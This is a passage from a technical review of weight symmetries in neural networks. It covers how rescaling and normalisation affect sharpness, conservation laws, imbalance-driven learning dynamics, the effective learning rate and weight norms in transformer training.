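Dinh and colleagues also give an argument that requires neither ReLU nor weight symmetry. They leave the network unchanged and write its weights θ in new coordinates η, with θ = g(η). At a minimum, the Hessian of the loss L(g(η)) with respect to η is JᵀHJ, where H is the Hessian with respect to θ and J is the matrix of derivatives of g. For example, if a program stores a weight at a tenth of its value, the curvature with respect to the stored value is 100 times as large.

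A nonlinear change of coordinates can make one minimum sharper without affecting the others. Dinh and colleagues construct one that only moves points inside a ball around a chosen minimum. If it shrinks a smaller ball around the same minimum from radius r to radius ρ, the curvature there grows by a factor of (r/ρ)². A ρ larger than r lowers the curvature instead. Applying this to several minima can change their order of sharpness. Measuring how sensitive the function is to its inputs doesn't help either, since standardising the input data changes those gradients too.

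A change of coordinates is a reparametrization, which rewrites the loss, whereas a weight symmetry moves to another point of the same loss. Reparametrization can also reduce curvature further than rescaling can. In the two-weight network, rescaling never brings the larger eigenvalue below 4, because w² + a² is at least 2wa. Storing both weights at ten times their value divides every curvature by 100, which lowers the smallest possible value of that eigenvalue to 0.04.

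Kristiadi and colleagues reply that curvature does not depend on the coordinates if the metric is transformed along with them. A metric is a matrix G that assigns the squared length δᵀGδ to a small step δ. The Euclidean metric is G = I. The same step has different entries in new coordinates, so G has to change to keep its length the same. At a minimum, the Hessian H changes by the same rule, so G⁻¹H changes only by a change of basis, and its eigenvalues, trace and determinant stay the same. For the weight stored at a tenth of its value, H and G both grow by a factor of 100, and their ratio is the original curvature. The curvature seemed to change only because G = I was used again in the new coordinates.

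This works for any metric, so it does not determine which one to choose. If one researcher starts from the Euclidean metric for θ and another from the Euclidean metric for η, neither's results will change under further changes of coordinates, but the two may disagree about which minimum is sharper. Kristiadi and colleagues do not resolve this, but they observe that an optimizer already implies a metric, which is Euclidean for gradient descent and depends on past squared gradients for Adam. When they included the metric in the measurement, Adam's minima were much sharper than those of stochastic gradient descent.

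They also leave weight symmetries to future work, so their reply does not answer the rescaling argument. The points (1, 2) and (0.1, 20) have curvatures of 5 and 400.01 under the Euclidean metric, and tracking the metric through a change of coordinates preserves this difference. The difference disappears only if the metric varies along the orbit so that G(Tθ) = T⁻ᵀG(θ)T⁻¹. The Euclidean metric meets this condition only if T is orthogonal, the same requirement as in the orthogonality test.

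The Fisher information matrix is one metric that meets the condition for every weight symmetry. It measures how much a small step changes the network's predicted probabilities. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) define sharpness as the trace of G⁻¹H, where G is this matrix. But a step along a rescaling orbit changes no predictions, so the Fisher matrix gives it length zero and has no inverse. Their main theorem assumes that the matrix is positive definite near every minimum, which a ReLU network's rescaling symmetry rules out. In their experiments, they keep only the matrix's diagonal and add a small constant to each entry. They acknowledge that the result is only approximately invariant.

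### From sharp copies to a claim about generalisation

The rescaling results refute the claim that every sharp minimum generalises badly, but not the claim that flat minima generalise well. Refuting the second claim would require a function that generalises badly and has a flat copy. Rescaling cannot produce such copies at will, because lowering the curvature in one layer raises it in the other, as the bound of 4 in the two-weight network shows. Ahmed and colleagues write that rescaling can make sharpness arbitrarily large or small, but they prove only that it can make sharpness arbitrarily large.

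*Towards Theoretically Understanding Why SGD Generalizes Better Than ADAM in Deep Learning* (2020) also argues that a sharp minimum cannot become arbitrarily flat, because scaling a whole layer does not change the ratio between the curvatures of two weights in that layer. The ratio is indeed unchanged, but this does not prove the claim, since both curvatures could shrink together if the other layer's curvatures did not grow. Arbitrarily flat copies exist in networks with weight normalisation, which stores each weight vector as a length and a direction vector. As Dinh and colleagues note, multiplying the direction vector by any positive number changes the curvature but not the function.

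The theorems also show only that sharp copies exist, while Keskar and colleagues made a claim about the minima that training reaches. Dinh and colleagues accept that among those minima, the ones that generalise well tend to be flatter. Zhang and colleagues found that they could change the measured flatness of image classifiers at will by rescaling them, but that it quickly returned to a more typical value with further training. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to end at the sharpened copies.

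This answers one objection to the correlation, but the correlation is still not very robust. Zhang and colleagues found that, even without deliberate rescaling, it was significantly worse for some common alternatives to stochastic gradient descent, including Adam and Entropy-SGD, which is designed to find wide valleys.

Ordinary training can also end at a minimum that is sharp by Keskar and colleagues' measure but generalises well. When they trained their deep CIFAR-10 network on randomly shifted, rotated and mirrored images, the large-batch version reached 90.26% test accuracy, against 89.82% for small batches. The large-batch network's sharpness was still 469, compared with 8.68 for the small-batch network trained without these changes to the images.

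Part of the original difference in flatness may also come from the size of the weights rather than the function the networks compute. The small-batch solutions were 3 to 10 times as far from their starting points as the large-batch ones, so their weights may well have been larger. All six networks used batch normalisation, which makes the output insensitive to the overall size of the weights before it. In such a network, a step of fixed size changes the output less when the weights are larger, so the minimum appears flatter.

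Flat minima that generalise badly are stronger evidence against the hypothesis. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks and found that whether flatness implies good generalisation depends on the data and the architecture. In some settings, it provably does. In others, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and algorithms that minimise sharpness also fail to find networks that generalise well. In a third group of settings, flattest networks that generalise badly exist, but the algorithms still find good solutions, so something other than low sharpness must explain their success.

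Zhang and colleagues propose a different quantity, P(f), the probability that randomly drawn initial weights give the function f. It is a property of the function, so all equivalent networks have the same value. P(f) is a kind of volume that cannot be infinite, because the distribution of the initial weights gives very little probability to regions far from zero. For a network with seven binary inputs, they estimated P(f) from 10⁸ random weight settings and examined the 1,000 functions that training produced most often. Functions with a higher P(f) tended to have flatter minima. On image data, log P(f) predicted test error much more reliably than flatness did, and rescaling did not affect log P(f).

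They regard flatness as an imperfect local measure of this volume. If they are right, flatness can correlate with generalisation in ordinary training without causing it, and the correlation will fail wherever the local curvature is not typical of the whole region. P(f) also depends on the choice of distribution for the initial weights, but that choice is part of the training procedure.

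## Training from equal functions with unequal layer scales

Rescaling a network before training affects more than the first few steps. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, the effect lasts for the whole run. The reason is that each ReLU neuron has a quantity that rescaling changes and gradient flow does not. This is the imbalance δ, the squared outgoing weight minus the squared norm of the incoming weights:

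δ = a² − ‖w‖².

The incoming weights w include the neuron's bias, if it has one. Rescaling the neuron by c changes δ to a²/c² − c²‖w‖². If a and w are both nonzero, this strictly decreases from plus infinity to minus infinity as c grows from zero, so each point on the neuron's rescaling orbit has a different value of δ.

### The conservation law

The law follows from the symmetry of the loss. Rescaling leaves the loss unchanged, so L(cw, a/c) = L(w, a) for every positive c. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives

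w·∇_w L − a ∂L/∂a = 0.

Gradient flow moves w at the rate −∇_w L and a at the rate −∂L/∂a. The imbalance therefore changes at the rate

dδ/dt = −2a ∂L/∂a + 2w·∇_w L = 0.

Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this for fully connected networks of any depth with ReLU, leaky ReLU or linear activations. If a neuron has several outgoing weights, a² becomes their squared norm. Summing over a layer's neurons shows that the difference between the squared norms of two successive weight matrices is also constant, which holds for convolutional layers too. Where no nonlinear function separates two weight matrices W and A, the whole matrix AᵀA − WWᵀ is constant. Permutations give no such law because their orbits consist of separate points, with no path along which to differentiate.

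A constant difference between layers' squared norms matters less as the weights grow. Du and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network for 10,000 steps, starting all weights with the same small variance. The first layer had many more weights than the second, so its squared norm started at about 10 and the second layer's at about 1. By the end, they were 55.50 and 45.65. The difference had hardly changed, but the ratio had fallen from about 10 to 1.2. Du and colleagues argue that trained networks often have layers of similar size because the differences between layers start small when all layers do, and stay small.

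The imbalance δ can also determine how sharp the final minimum is. In the two-weight network with target 2, the larger curvature at a minimum is w² + a², which equals √(δ² + 16). Gradient flow from (1, 1) ends at a minimum with curvature 4, while starting from (10, 0.1), which gives the same function, leads to a curvature of about 100.

### Outgoing weights that cannot change sign

A positive imbalance can prevent training from reaching the best solution. Since a² = δ + ‖w‖², a positive δ stops a from passing through zero, so a keeps its starting sign throughout training. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) describes the weights with a given positive δ as a hyperboloid with two separate sheets, one for each sign of a. A linear neuron, a(w·x), can still reach a minimum, because both sheets contain minima and w can point either way. But a ReLU neuron whose outgoing weight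 starts positive can never learn to produce a negative output.

Suppose f(x) = a ReLU(wx) is trained on x = 1 with target −2, with half the squared error as the loss. The settings (w, a) = (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) compute the same function and differ only by a factor of 2 in the scale of each layer. Gradient flow conserves δ = a² − w², which is −0.75 for the first setting and 0.75 for the second. From (1, 0.5), a passes through zero and the network reaches the target. From (0.5, 1), a cannot fall below √0.75 (about 0.87), so w falls to zero instead. The neuron then switches off, its gradient vanishes, and the loss stays at 2.

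This obstacle mainly affects small networks with one output. A wide network with random weights almost always has outgoing weights of both signs. With two or more outputs, a neuron's outgoing weights form a vector, which can reverse direction without passing through zero. A large finite step can also move a single outgoing weight across zero.

### Finite steps, weight decay and gradient noise

Practical training does not follow gradient flow, so the imbalance drifts. For one gradient step of size η, with gradients g_a and g_w, the terms proportional to η cancel by the symmetry, which leaves

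δ_new = δ + η²(g_a² − ‖g_w‖²).

Halving the step size cuts the drift per step to a quarter. The same training time then takes twice as many steps, so the total drift falls by about half. In the two-weight network with output error e, the formula becomes δ_new = δ(1 − η²e²). With η = 0.01 and e = −1, each step shrinks the imbalance by 0.01%. With many inputs, g_w need not be parallel to w, so the imbalance can also grow.

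Du and colleagues analysed finite steps for matrix factorisation, which is equivalent to training a two-layer linear network. They proved that the imbalance stays small if the weights start small enough and the step size shrinks suitably over time. For rank-one matrices and a constant step size, they proved the weaker result that the relevant parts of the two factors stay within a constant ratio of each other.

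Weight decay removes the imbalance δ much faster. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) shows that adding the penalty (λ/2)(a² + ‖w‖²) to the loss gives δ(t) = δ(0)e^(−2λt), so the imbalance decays exponentially without changing sign.

Gradient noise can change the imbalance even where the full gradient is zero. The loss on each batch has the same rescaling symmetry as the full loss, so the terms proportional to η cancel for every batch separately, leaving only the η² term. Suppose the two-weight network has two training examples, both with x = 1, with targets 1 and 3. The full loss has a minimum at (w, a) = (1, 2), where gradient descent on both examples does not move the weights. With stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time, the error is still about 1 at every step, and a step size of 0.01 halves the imbalance in roughly 7,000 steps. In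 larger networks, the noise does not always lead to balance, because it stops changing the imbalance on average once the outgoing and incoming gradients have the same mean squared size.

Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out finite steps and noise. They cite several papers on how these effects add to the preference for simple solutions, including one on gradient noise by Ziyin, Wang and Wu. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) extends the conservation laws to include weight decay, momentum, noise and finite steps. It gives equations for how 12,751 combinations of weights in VGG-16, an image classifier, change during training.

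Adam does not follow the law even when its steps are small, because it does not move weights in proportion to their gradients. A first Adam step of 0.01 from (10, 0.1) changes the imbalance by about 0.2, 20 times as much as a gradient step with η = 0.01 does.

### How fast a neuron changes direction and strength

Starting from a rescaled network is equivalent to starting from the original one with different step sizes for different layers. In the notation of the orthogonality test, a gradient step from the rescaled weights Tθ gives

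Tθ − ηT⁻ᵀg = T(θ − η(TᵀT)⁻¹g).

Suppose T rescales one neuron by c. Training from the rescaled weights then gives the same function at every step as training from the original weights with the step size divided by c² for the neuron's incoming weights and multiplied by c² for its outgoing weights.

Kunin and colleagues worked out how this affects what a neuron learns. A ReLU neuron without a bias contributes q ReLU(u·x) to the output, where u = w/‖w‖ is its direction and q = a‖w‖ its strength. The direction determines which inputs switch the neuron on. Under gradient flow,

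dq/dt = −(a² + ‖w‖²) ∂L/∂q and du/dt = −(1/‖w‖²) ∇_u L,

where ∇_u L includes only changes that keep u at length 1. Equivalent neurons with the same q and u have the same slopes ∂L/∂q and ∇_u L. The scale enters only through the two factors in front, which depend on q and δ:

a² + ‖w‖² = √(δ² + 4q²) and ‖w‖² = ½(√(δ² + 4q²) − δ).

The table shows these factors for three equivalent neurons of strength 1.

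| Imbalance δ | Outgoing weight | Norm of incoming weights | Speed factor for strength | Speed factor for direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5.66 | 0.18 | 32.06 | 32.03 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −32 | 0.18 | 5.66 | 32.06 | 0.031 |

Reversing the sign of the imbalance does not affect how fast the strength changes, but it changes how fast the direction turns by a factor of about 1,000. A small movement turns a short incoming vector through a large angle, and the vector's gradient is also larger because it is multiplied by the larger outgoing weight.

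Kunin and colleagues relate this to the distinction between lazy learning, in which the network behaves throughout training much like its linear approximation at the start, and rich learning, in which it develops new features. They solved the equations exactly for a linear network with one hidden neuron, f(x) = a(w·x), whose function depends only on the vector β = aw. With a large positive imbalance, learning is lazy, and β follows the same path as in ordinary linear regression. With zero imbalance, learning is rich, and the neuron's response to the data changes substantially. With a large negative imbalance, β first changes only in length, then turns slowly after a delay that increases with the size of the imbalance.

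If several solutions fit the data, the imbalance can also affect which function the network learns. For example, suppose a linear neuron starts with β = (0.01, 0.01) and trains on a single example, x = (1, 0) with target 1. With a very large positive imbalance, β moves along the input and ends at (1, 0.01). With a very large negative imbalance, β keeps its direction and ends at (1, 1). Both networks fit the example, but for the new input (0, 1), the first predicts 0.01 and the second predicts 1. Kunin and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off between finding the smallest β that fits the data and preserving the starting direction.

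When the imbalance is positive, the neurons of a ReLU network change direction quickly, so different inputs activate them. The network can therefore learn new features while its weights move very little. When the imbalance is large and negative, the neurons' directions stay almost fixed, and the network fits the data by changing their strengths. If there are too few neurons for this to work, they begin to change direction later in training.

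Kunin and colleagues confirmed this by training a wide two-layer ReLU network on data generated by a narrow one. When the starting weights were small overall, a positive imbalance aligned the wide network's neurons with those of the narrow network and gave the lowest test loss, but a negative imbalance produced no alignment.

Their theory does not cover deeper nonlinear networks, so they tested these experimentally. They divided the first layer's initial weights by α and, in models without normalisation layers, multiplied the last layer's by α to preserve the function. With α above 1, the first-layer filters of image classifiers looked more like edge detectors, and networks needed fewer examples to learn a synthetic task with a hierarchical structure. A one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic generalised much sooner after memorising its training data when its embeddings started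 smaller, although the embeddings made up less than 6% of its parameters.

### One neuron or eight

The imbalance can also affect how a network divides a feature among its neurons, even if the final function stays the same. Wang studies this by training a student network to imitate a fixed teacher, which is a single ReLU neuron. The inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the loss is half the average squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs.

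When the student is also a single neuron, it always matches the teacher eventually, but the time this takes depends on the imbalance. Wang compares two equivalent students with imbalances D and −D and measures how long each takes for the cosine of its angle to the teacher to reach 1 − ε. For large D, this time is proportional, up to bounded factors, to (1/D) log(1/ε) for the first student and D log(1/ε) for the second, so the second takes longer by a factor that grows as D².

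The two students also pass through different functions during training. The slow student first adjusts its strength to suit its current direction and only then turns towards the teacher. Wang proves that no change in the speed of training could make the two paths match.

In the main example, D is 32, and two networks each start with eight student neurons that have the same direction and a strength of 1/8. In the first network, all eight neurons have the same imbalance, so they stay identical, turn towards the teacher together and keep a strength of 1/8. In the second, one neuron has an imbalance of 32 and the other seven have −32. The neuron with an imbalance of 32 is the fast one. It learns the teacher's direction and reaches a strength of 1, while the strengths of the other seven fall to zero. Both networks compute the same function at the start and the teacher's function at the end.

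The fast neuron starts with an outgoing weight of 5.66 and incoming weights with a norm of 0.022, while each slow neuron starts with an outgoing weight of 0.022 and incoming weights with a norm of 5.66. At the start, the fast neuron's direction changes about 65,500 times as fast as theirs. It matches the teacher before the slow neurons have turned noticeably, which removes most of the error that would have made them turn. Wang proves that the slow neurons' total rotation from then on is at most a constant divided by D². Because they still point away from the teacher, any remaining strength would add error, so training reduces it to zero. Their outgoing weights vanish, but their incoming weights keep a norm of about 5.66.

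The two starting networks lie on the same rescaling orbit, but the two trained networks do not, because rescaling and reordering cannot turn eight strengths of 1/8 into one strength of 1 and seven of 0. Pruning any neuron from the first trained network removes an eighth of its output, while the seven neurons with zero strength can be pruned from the second without changing its output. Despite this difference, the two networks have nearly the same sum of squared weights, 256.01 for the first, if all its imbalances are 32, and 256.06 for the second.

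The theorem for the mixed case depends on strong assumptions. The network has two layers and no biases, and the data are Gaussian and unlimited. All student neurons start as exact duplicates, at an angle of at most 60 degrees to the teacher. D must exceed a threshold that grows with the number of neurons. The result holds for gradient flow and for gradient descent with steps that are small compared with 1/D. If the neurons start only approximately identical, Wang proves that the intended neuron still reaches the teacher first, but showing that the others fade away requires further conditions. Weight decay would barely affect the early selection, which takes a time of order 1/D, but it could erase the slow neurons' imbalance before they rotated on their own.

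Experiments relaxed some of these assumptions. With finite samples, the same neuron won in every run. Wang also trained eight students with different starting directions on two teacher neurons in ten dimensions. Giving the positive imbalance to neurons 2 and 3 instead of 1 and 4 changed which neurons learned the two features, in all 20 runs at every imbalance tested. When both of the chosen neurons started closer to the same teacher, other neurons could keep part of the second feature, so the starting direction matters as well as the scale.

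### Choosing the scale before training

An optimizer that is equivariant under rescaling avoids these effects. Path-SGD, which Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro introduced in 2015, was an early attempt to build rescaling invariance into training. It replaces Euclidean distance with a geometry that is based on the paths from input to output and is unaffected by rescaling. According to Du and colleagues, it outperformed gradient descent and the adaptive optimizer AdaGrad on several classification tasks.

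Another option is to keep the usual optimizer and choose a better point on the orbit. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) does this once, before training starts. Its method, PathCond, uses the path-lifting Φ(θ), which lists the product of the weights along each path to an output. For f(x) = a ReLU(wx + b), the list is (aw, ab). Rescaling leaves every product unchanged because the scaling factors cancel along each path.

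Near a given weight setting, the loss depends on the weights only through Φ, so it can be written as ℓ(Φ). If J is the matrix of derivatives of Φ with respect to the weights, gradient flow changes Φ at the rate

dΦ/dt = −P ∇ℓ(Φ), with P = JJᵀ.

Networks on the same rescaling orbit have the same Φ and ∇ℓ, so the scale affects this equation only through P. Lebeurrier and colleagues look for the rescaling that brings P closest to a multiple of the identity matrix. Training would then change Φ roughly as gradient descent directly on Φ would, which they take as their ideal.

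P is far too large to compute, since ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 10⁵³ paths. JᵀJ has the same non-zero eigenvalues but only one row per weight, and the final criterion needs only its diagonal. The i-th diagonal entry, gᵢ, is the squared length of the derivative of Φ with respect to weight i, and a single backward pass gives them all. The criterion is equivalent to minimising the ratio of the arithmetic mean of the gᵢ to their geometric mean, which is smallest when all the gᵢ are equal. The algorithm adjusts one neuron at a time and usually converges within ten rounds.

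For a single neuron with several inputs and no bias, gᵢ is a² for each incoming weight and ‖w‖² for the outgoing one, so the criterion chooses a² = ‖w‖², or zero imbalance. But here P = a²I + wwᵀ, which is closest to a multiple of the identity when a is very large and w is very small, so the criterion fails to find the best rescaling by its own standard. Its derivation assumes that JᵀJ is invertible, which is never true in a network with a rescaling symmetry because Φ is constant along the orbit. Lebeurrier and colleagues acknowledge that the matrix may have zero eigenvalues but use the criterion anyway, so its main support comes from experiments.

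The tests of PathCond used CIFAR-10 images and fully connected networks with two to eight hidden layers, with results averaged over three runs. With PathCond, the networks reached 99% training accuracy in up to 1.5 times fewer epochs, and the gain was largest with three hidden layers. Equinormalization, an earlier method that rescales the network throughout training to keep a norm of the weights small, gave no speedup. In a convolutional network, PathCond reached a best test accuracy of 80%, compared with 77% for both the unmodified network and Equinormalization. Computing PathCond's rescaling took between 22% and 103% of the time of one epoch.

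These gains were largest at small learning rates and faded as the learning rate increased. Since rescaling amounts to changing each layer's step size, some of the speedup may come from larger effective steps, which a better learning rate could also provide. If all layers have the same width and the starting weights are not unusually small, the gᵢ are already nearly equal and there is little to correct. There is more room for improvement when layer widths differ greatly. In autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it, PathCond helped more when the middle layers were narrower. Lebeurrier and colleagues have not yet adapted the method to Adam or to transformers.

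### Raising the curvature to slow fine-tuning

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a related change to slow training deliberately, so that openly released models are harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes. Their method, SpecDef, increases the largest singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions) of selected weight matrices. A compensating change keeps the model's outputs the same, but the largest curvature of the loss rises, so gradient descent needs smaller steps and therefore more of them. In most architectures, neighbouring layers cannot absorb the compensation, so SpecDef inserts additional linear layers. In those cases, it is not strictly a weight symmetry, because it changes the architecture as well as the weights. Rosati and colleagues also prove that a broad class of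 such methods, including their own, cannot stop an attacker with sufficient knowledge from restoring fast training.

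## Weights followed by a normalisation layer

Multiplying the weights directly before a normalisation layer by any positive factor leaves the network's function unchanged, so only their direction affects the output. No other weights have to change to compensate, as the outgoing weights must when a ReLU neuron is rescaled. The length of the weight vector still affects training, because the same step turns a long vector less than a short one.

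### Batch, layer and weight normalisation

Batch normalisation takes a neuron's weighted sum w·x, subtracts its mean over the current batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation over that batch. It then applies a learned gain and shift. Layer normalisation handles each example separately, using the mean and standard deviation over all neurons in the layer. Weight normalisation instead divides a learned vector v by its length and multiplies the result by a learned scale s, giving the weights w = s v/‖v‖.

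Multiplying the weights (v, in weight normalisation) by c > 0 multiplies both the weighted sum and the number that divides it by c, so c cancels. Under batch and weight normalisation, each neuron can have its own factor. Under layer normalisation, the whole matrix must share one factor, as van Laarhoven (2017) points out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*. Most implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the symmetry very slightly inexact.

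### The effective learning rate

Let w now stand for all the weights that share one factor, so that L(cw) = L(w). The inverse-transpose law gives

∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c and H(cw) = H(w)/c²,

where H contains the second derivatives with respect to w alone. The curvature along the network's other weights does not change.

Differentiating L(cw) = L(w) with respect to c at c = 1 gives w·∇L(w) = 0. The gradient g is therefore perpendicular to the weights, and by Pythagoras' theorem

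‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖².

Every plain gradient step lengthens the weights unless the gradient is zero. Under gradient flow the η² term vanishes and the length stays constant, which is the conservation law for this symmetry.

To see how far a step turns the weights, write w = ‖w‖u, where u has length 1. The gradient at w is ∇L(u)/‖w‖, so the step leads to

w − ηg = ‖w‖ (u − (η/‖w‖²) ∇L(u)).

The direction of the weights changes as if they had length 1 and the learning rate were η/‖w‖², which is called the effective learning rate. Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, which removes the gradient's factor of 1/‖w‖, so Adam's effective learning rate is η/‖w‖.

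For example, suppose a neuron with weight normalisation and a fixed scale of 1 outputs w·x/‖w‖. The only input is x = (1, 0), the loss is 1 minus the output, and η is 0.5. The table compares two equivalent starting values of w that differ by a factor c = 2.

| | w = (0, 1) | w = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, 0) |
| Weights after a gradient step | (0.5, 1) | (0.25, 2) |
| Angle turned | 26.6° | 7.1° |
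| Weights after a first Adam step | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 2) |
| Angle turned | 26.6° | 14.0° |

For the longer vector to turn by 26.6° as well, the learning rate must be 2 under gradient descent, four times the original, and 1 under Adam.

### Weight decay as a control on training speed

Van Laarhoven shows that a penalty on large weights favours no function over any other here, because shrinking w towards zero makes the penalty λ‖w‖² as small as one likes without changing the function. The usual argument for the penalty, that large weights allow more complicated functions, therefore does not apply. The penalty affects training through the effective learning rate, which would otherwise fall as the weights grew. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) measured this rate in the first layer of a 32-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 images. Without weight decay, the effective learning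 rate fell by a factor of 10 in the first 50 epochs. With weight decay, it stayed roughly constant between the scheduled cuts in the learning rate.

Li and Arora (2019) prove in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning* that multiplying the weights by ρ has exactly the same effect on the functions the network computes later in training as multiplying the learning rate by 1/ρ². Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, so a run without decay passes through the same functions if its learning rate is multiplied by (1 − ηλ)⁻² at each step, apart from a small correction at the first step. With momentum, the growth factor is different but the equivalence still holds.

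They tested this on CIFAR-10 with another 32-layer ResNet, fixing its last layer and its normalisation gains and shifts so that the symmetry applied to all trained weights. The standard version used a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005. The equivalent version without weight decay multiplies the learning rate by 1.481 every epoch, so the rate reaches about 4 × 10¹² after 80 epochs. The two versions had similar training curves and accuracy.

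Under gradient flow, weight decay changes only how fast the network moves along its path through function space. With finite steps, this speed can also affect which solution the network reaches, so weight decay can improve generalisation. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* attributes nearly all of this improvement in networks with batch normalisation to the effective learning rate.

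### When growth and decay balance

Gradient steps lengthen the weights and decay shortens them, so the norm can settle where the two effects cancel. Let G be the length of the gradient at weights of length 1. At length ‖w‖ it is G/‖w‖, and one step of stochastic gradient descent with decay gives

‖w_new‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²G²/‖w‖².

For small ηλ, the norm stays constant when ‖w‖⁴ ≈ ηG²/(2λ). The effective learning rate is then √(2ηλ)/G, and each step turns the weights by about √(2ηλ) radians, regardless of G. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and no momentum, the angle is 0.01 radians, or 0.6°. Van Laarhoven derived the same fourth-root law for the norm. Dividing η by his squared norm gives an effective learning rate proportional to √(ηλ), which also fits his finding that the best η is inversely proportional to λ. His paper gives √(η/λ) instead, which must be a slip.

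AdamW applies decay separately from its adaptive step, whose length U hardly depends on the gradient's size. If successive updates are uncorrelated, the weight norm ‖w‖ settles near U√(η/(2λ)), and the angle per step is again about √(2ηλ). *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang et al., 2026) extends the calculation to momentum, which reduces the angle. For a fixed momentum setting, the angle still depends only on ηλ.

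This predicts that doubling η and halving λ should double the norm without changing the training speed. Wen and colleagues trained a language model once with (η, λ) = (0.002, 0.2) and once with (0.004, 0.1). The loss curves nearly coincided, and the query and key matrices they measured had roughly twice the norm in the second run. At a constant learning rate, the norm takes on the order of 1/(2ηλ) steps to reach the balance, which is 1,250 steps for both settings.

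The balance depends on steady gradient noise. Li and Arora analyse a linear classifier on separable data, where stochastic gradient descent finds the solution with either batch normalisation or weight decay, but not with both. Close to the solution the gradients are small, so decay shrinks the weights. This raises the effective learning rate until a step moves the weights away from the solution again, and the error cannot settle below a level of order √(ηλ). Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, find a similar cycle in a normalised regression model that they solve exactly. In that model, the balance point itself is unstable. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) attributes sudden spikes in the training loss to the same shrinking of the weight norm, which raises the largest Hessian eigenvalue past the limit for stable training.

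### Comparing sharpness at different weight norms

In the one-neuron example, (1, 0) and (2, 0) are both minima with the same output, but their non-zero curvatures are 1 and 0.25, so doubling the length of the weights makes a minimum look four times as flat.

Dinh and colleagues remark that weight normalisation weakens the link between flatness and generalisation more than ReLU rescaling does. Scaling v raises or lowers all the non-zero curvatures along v together, so every minimum, even one that generalises badly, has equivalent copies that are arbitrarily sharp with respect to v and others that are arbitrarily flat. The flat copies also have arbitrarily low sharpness in a random subspace.

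Ordinary training also produces differences in weight norm that make comparisons of sharpness misleading. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) compared networks trained with small and large batches. Without weight decay, the small-batch network had larger weights and seemed flatter. With weight decay, it had smaller weights and seemed sharper. Its weights shrank more because small batches mean more updates per epoch, and weight decay shrinks the weights at each update.

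Comparing networks at equal norm removes this effect. *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (2022) uses the largest Hessian eigenvalue at w/‖w‖, which equals ‖w‖² times the largest eigenvalue at w. In the example, this value is 1 at both minima. *BN-invariant sharpness regularizes the training model to better generalization* (2021) measures sharpness within a ball whose radius grows with the weight norm.

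Comparing the sharpness of networks with equal total norm is not enough if each neuron's weights can be rescaled by a different factor. Two neurons with weight lengths of 1 and 7 have the same total norm as two with lengths of 5 and 5, yet the networks can be equivalent and differ in sharpness. Each neuron's weights then need their own correction. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* does this for convolutional filters by scaling each filter's part of a random direction to that filter's norm. With this correction, it found that sharpness correlated well with generalisation error.

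### Which transformer weights have the symmetry

In the usual transformer layout, called pre-normalised, most matrices have no normalisation layer directly after them. Instead, each block adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, explain why this breaks the symmetry. The main exceptions are the query and key matrices in models with QK-norm, which normalises the queries and keys before taking their dot products.

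| Weights multiplied by c | Effect on the network |
|---|---|
| Query or key matrix, with QK-norm | None |
| Query or key matrix, without QK-norm | Dot products grow by a factor of c |
| Value or output matrix | Attention block adds c times as much to the residual stream |
| Up or down matrix of a SwiGLU layer | Feed-forward block adds c times as much to the residual stream |
| Gate matrix of a SwiGLU layer | Output changes nonlinearly |
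| Token embeddings | Starting vector grows relative to what the blocks add |
| Final output matrix | Scores for the next token grow by a factor of c |

The symmetry does hold jointly for the token embeddings and every matrix that writes to the residual stream (the attention output and feed-forward down matrices of all layers). Multiplying them all by the same positive factor scales the whole stream by that factor, which the next normalisation layer removes. This requires a normalisation layer before the final output matrix, and it fails if that matrix shares its weights with the embeddings.

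### Weight norms in language-model training

The effective learning rate might therefore be a poor guide to transformer training. Liu and colleagues tested this on a Llama-style model with 124 million parameters and QK-norm, trained with AdamW on web text. They compared a reference run that used a weight decay of 0.1 with a run that had no decay but started from the same weights and saw the same data in the same order. With the original learning rate, the second run's loss departed substantially from the reference. They then adjusted its learning rate after warm-up so that η/‖W‖ matched the reference at every step. This meant raising the learning rate to about 0.04, whereas the usual peak for this model was 0.0018. The average gap between the two smoothed loss curves was then 0.0048, smaller than the gap from changing only the random starting weights (0.0111) or only the data order (0.0162).

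Symmetry alone does not explain this agreement. In related runs with prescribed norms, removing QK-norm increased the average gap from 0.0023 to 0.0052. Also holding the RMSNorm gains fixed increased it to 0.0184, even though this change brings the model closer to exact scale invariance. Liu and colleagues do not identify the cause, and they limit their claim to the loss, since runs with matching losses may still learn different weights.

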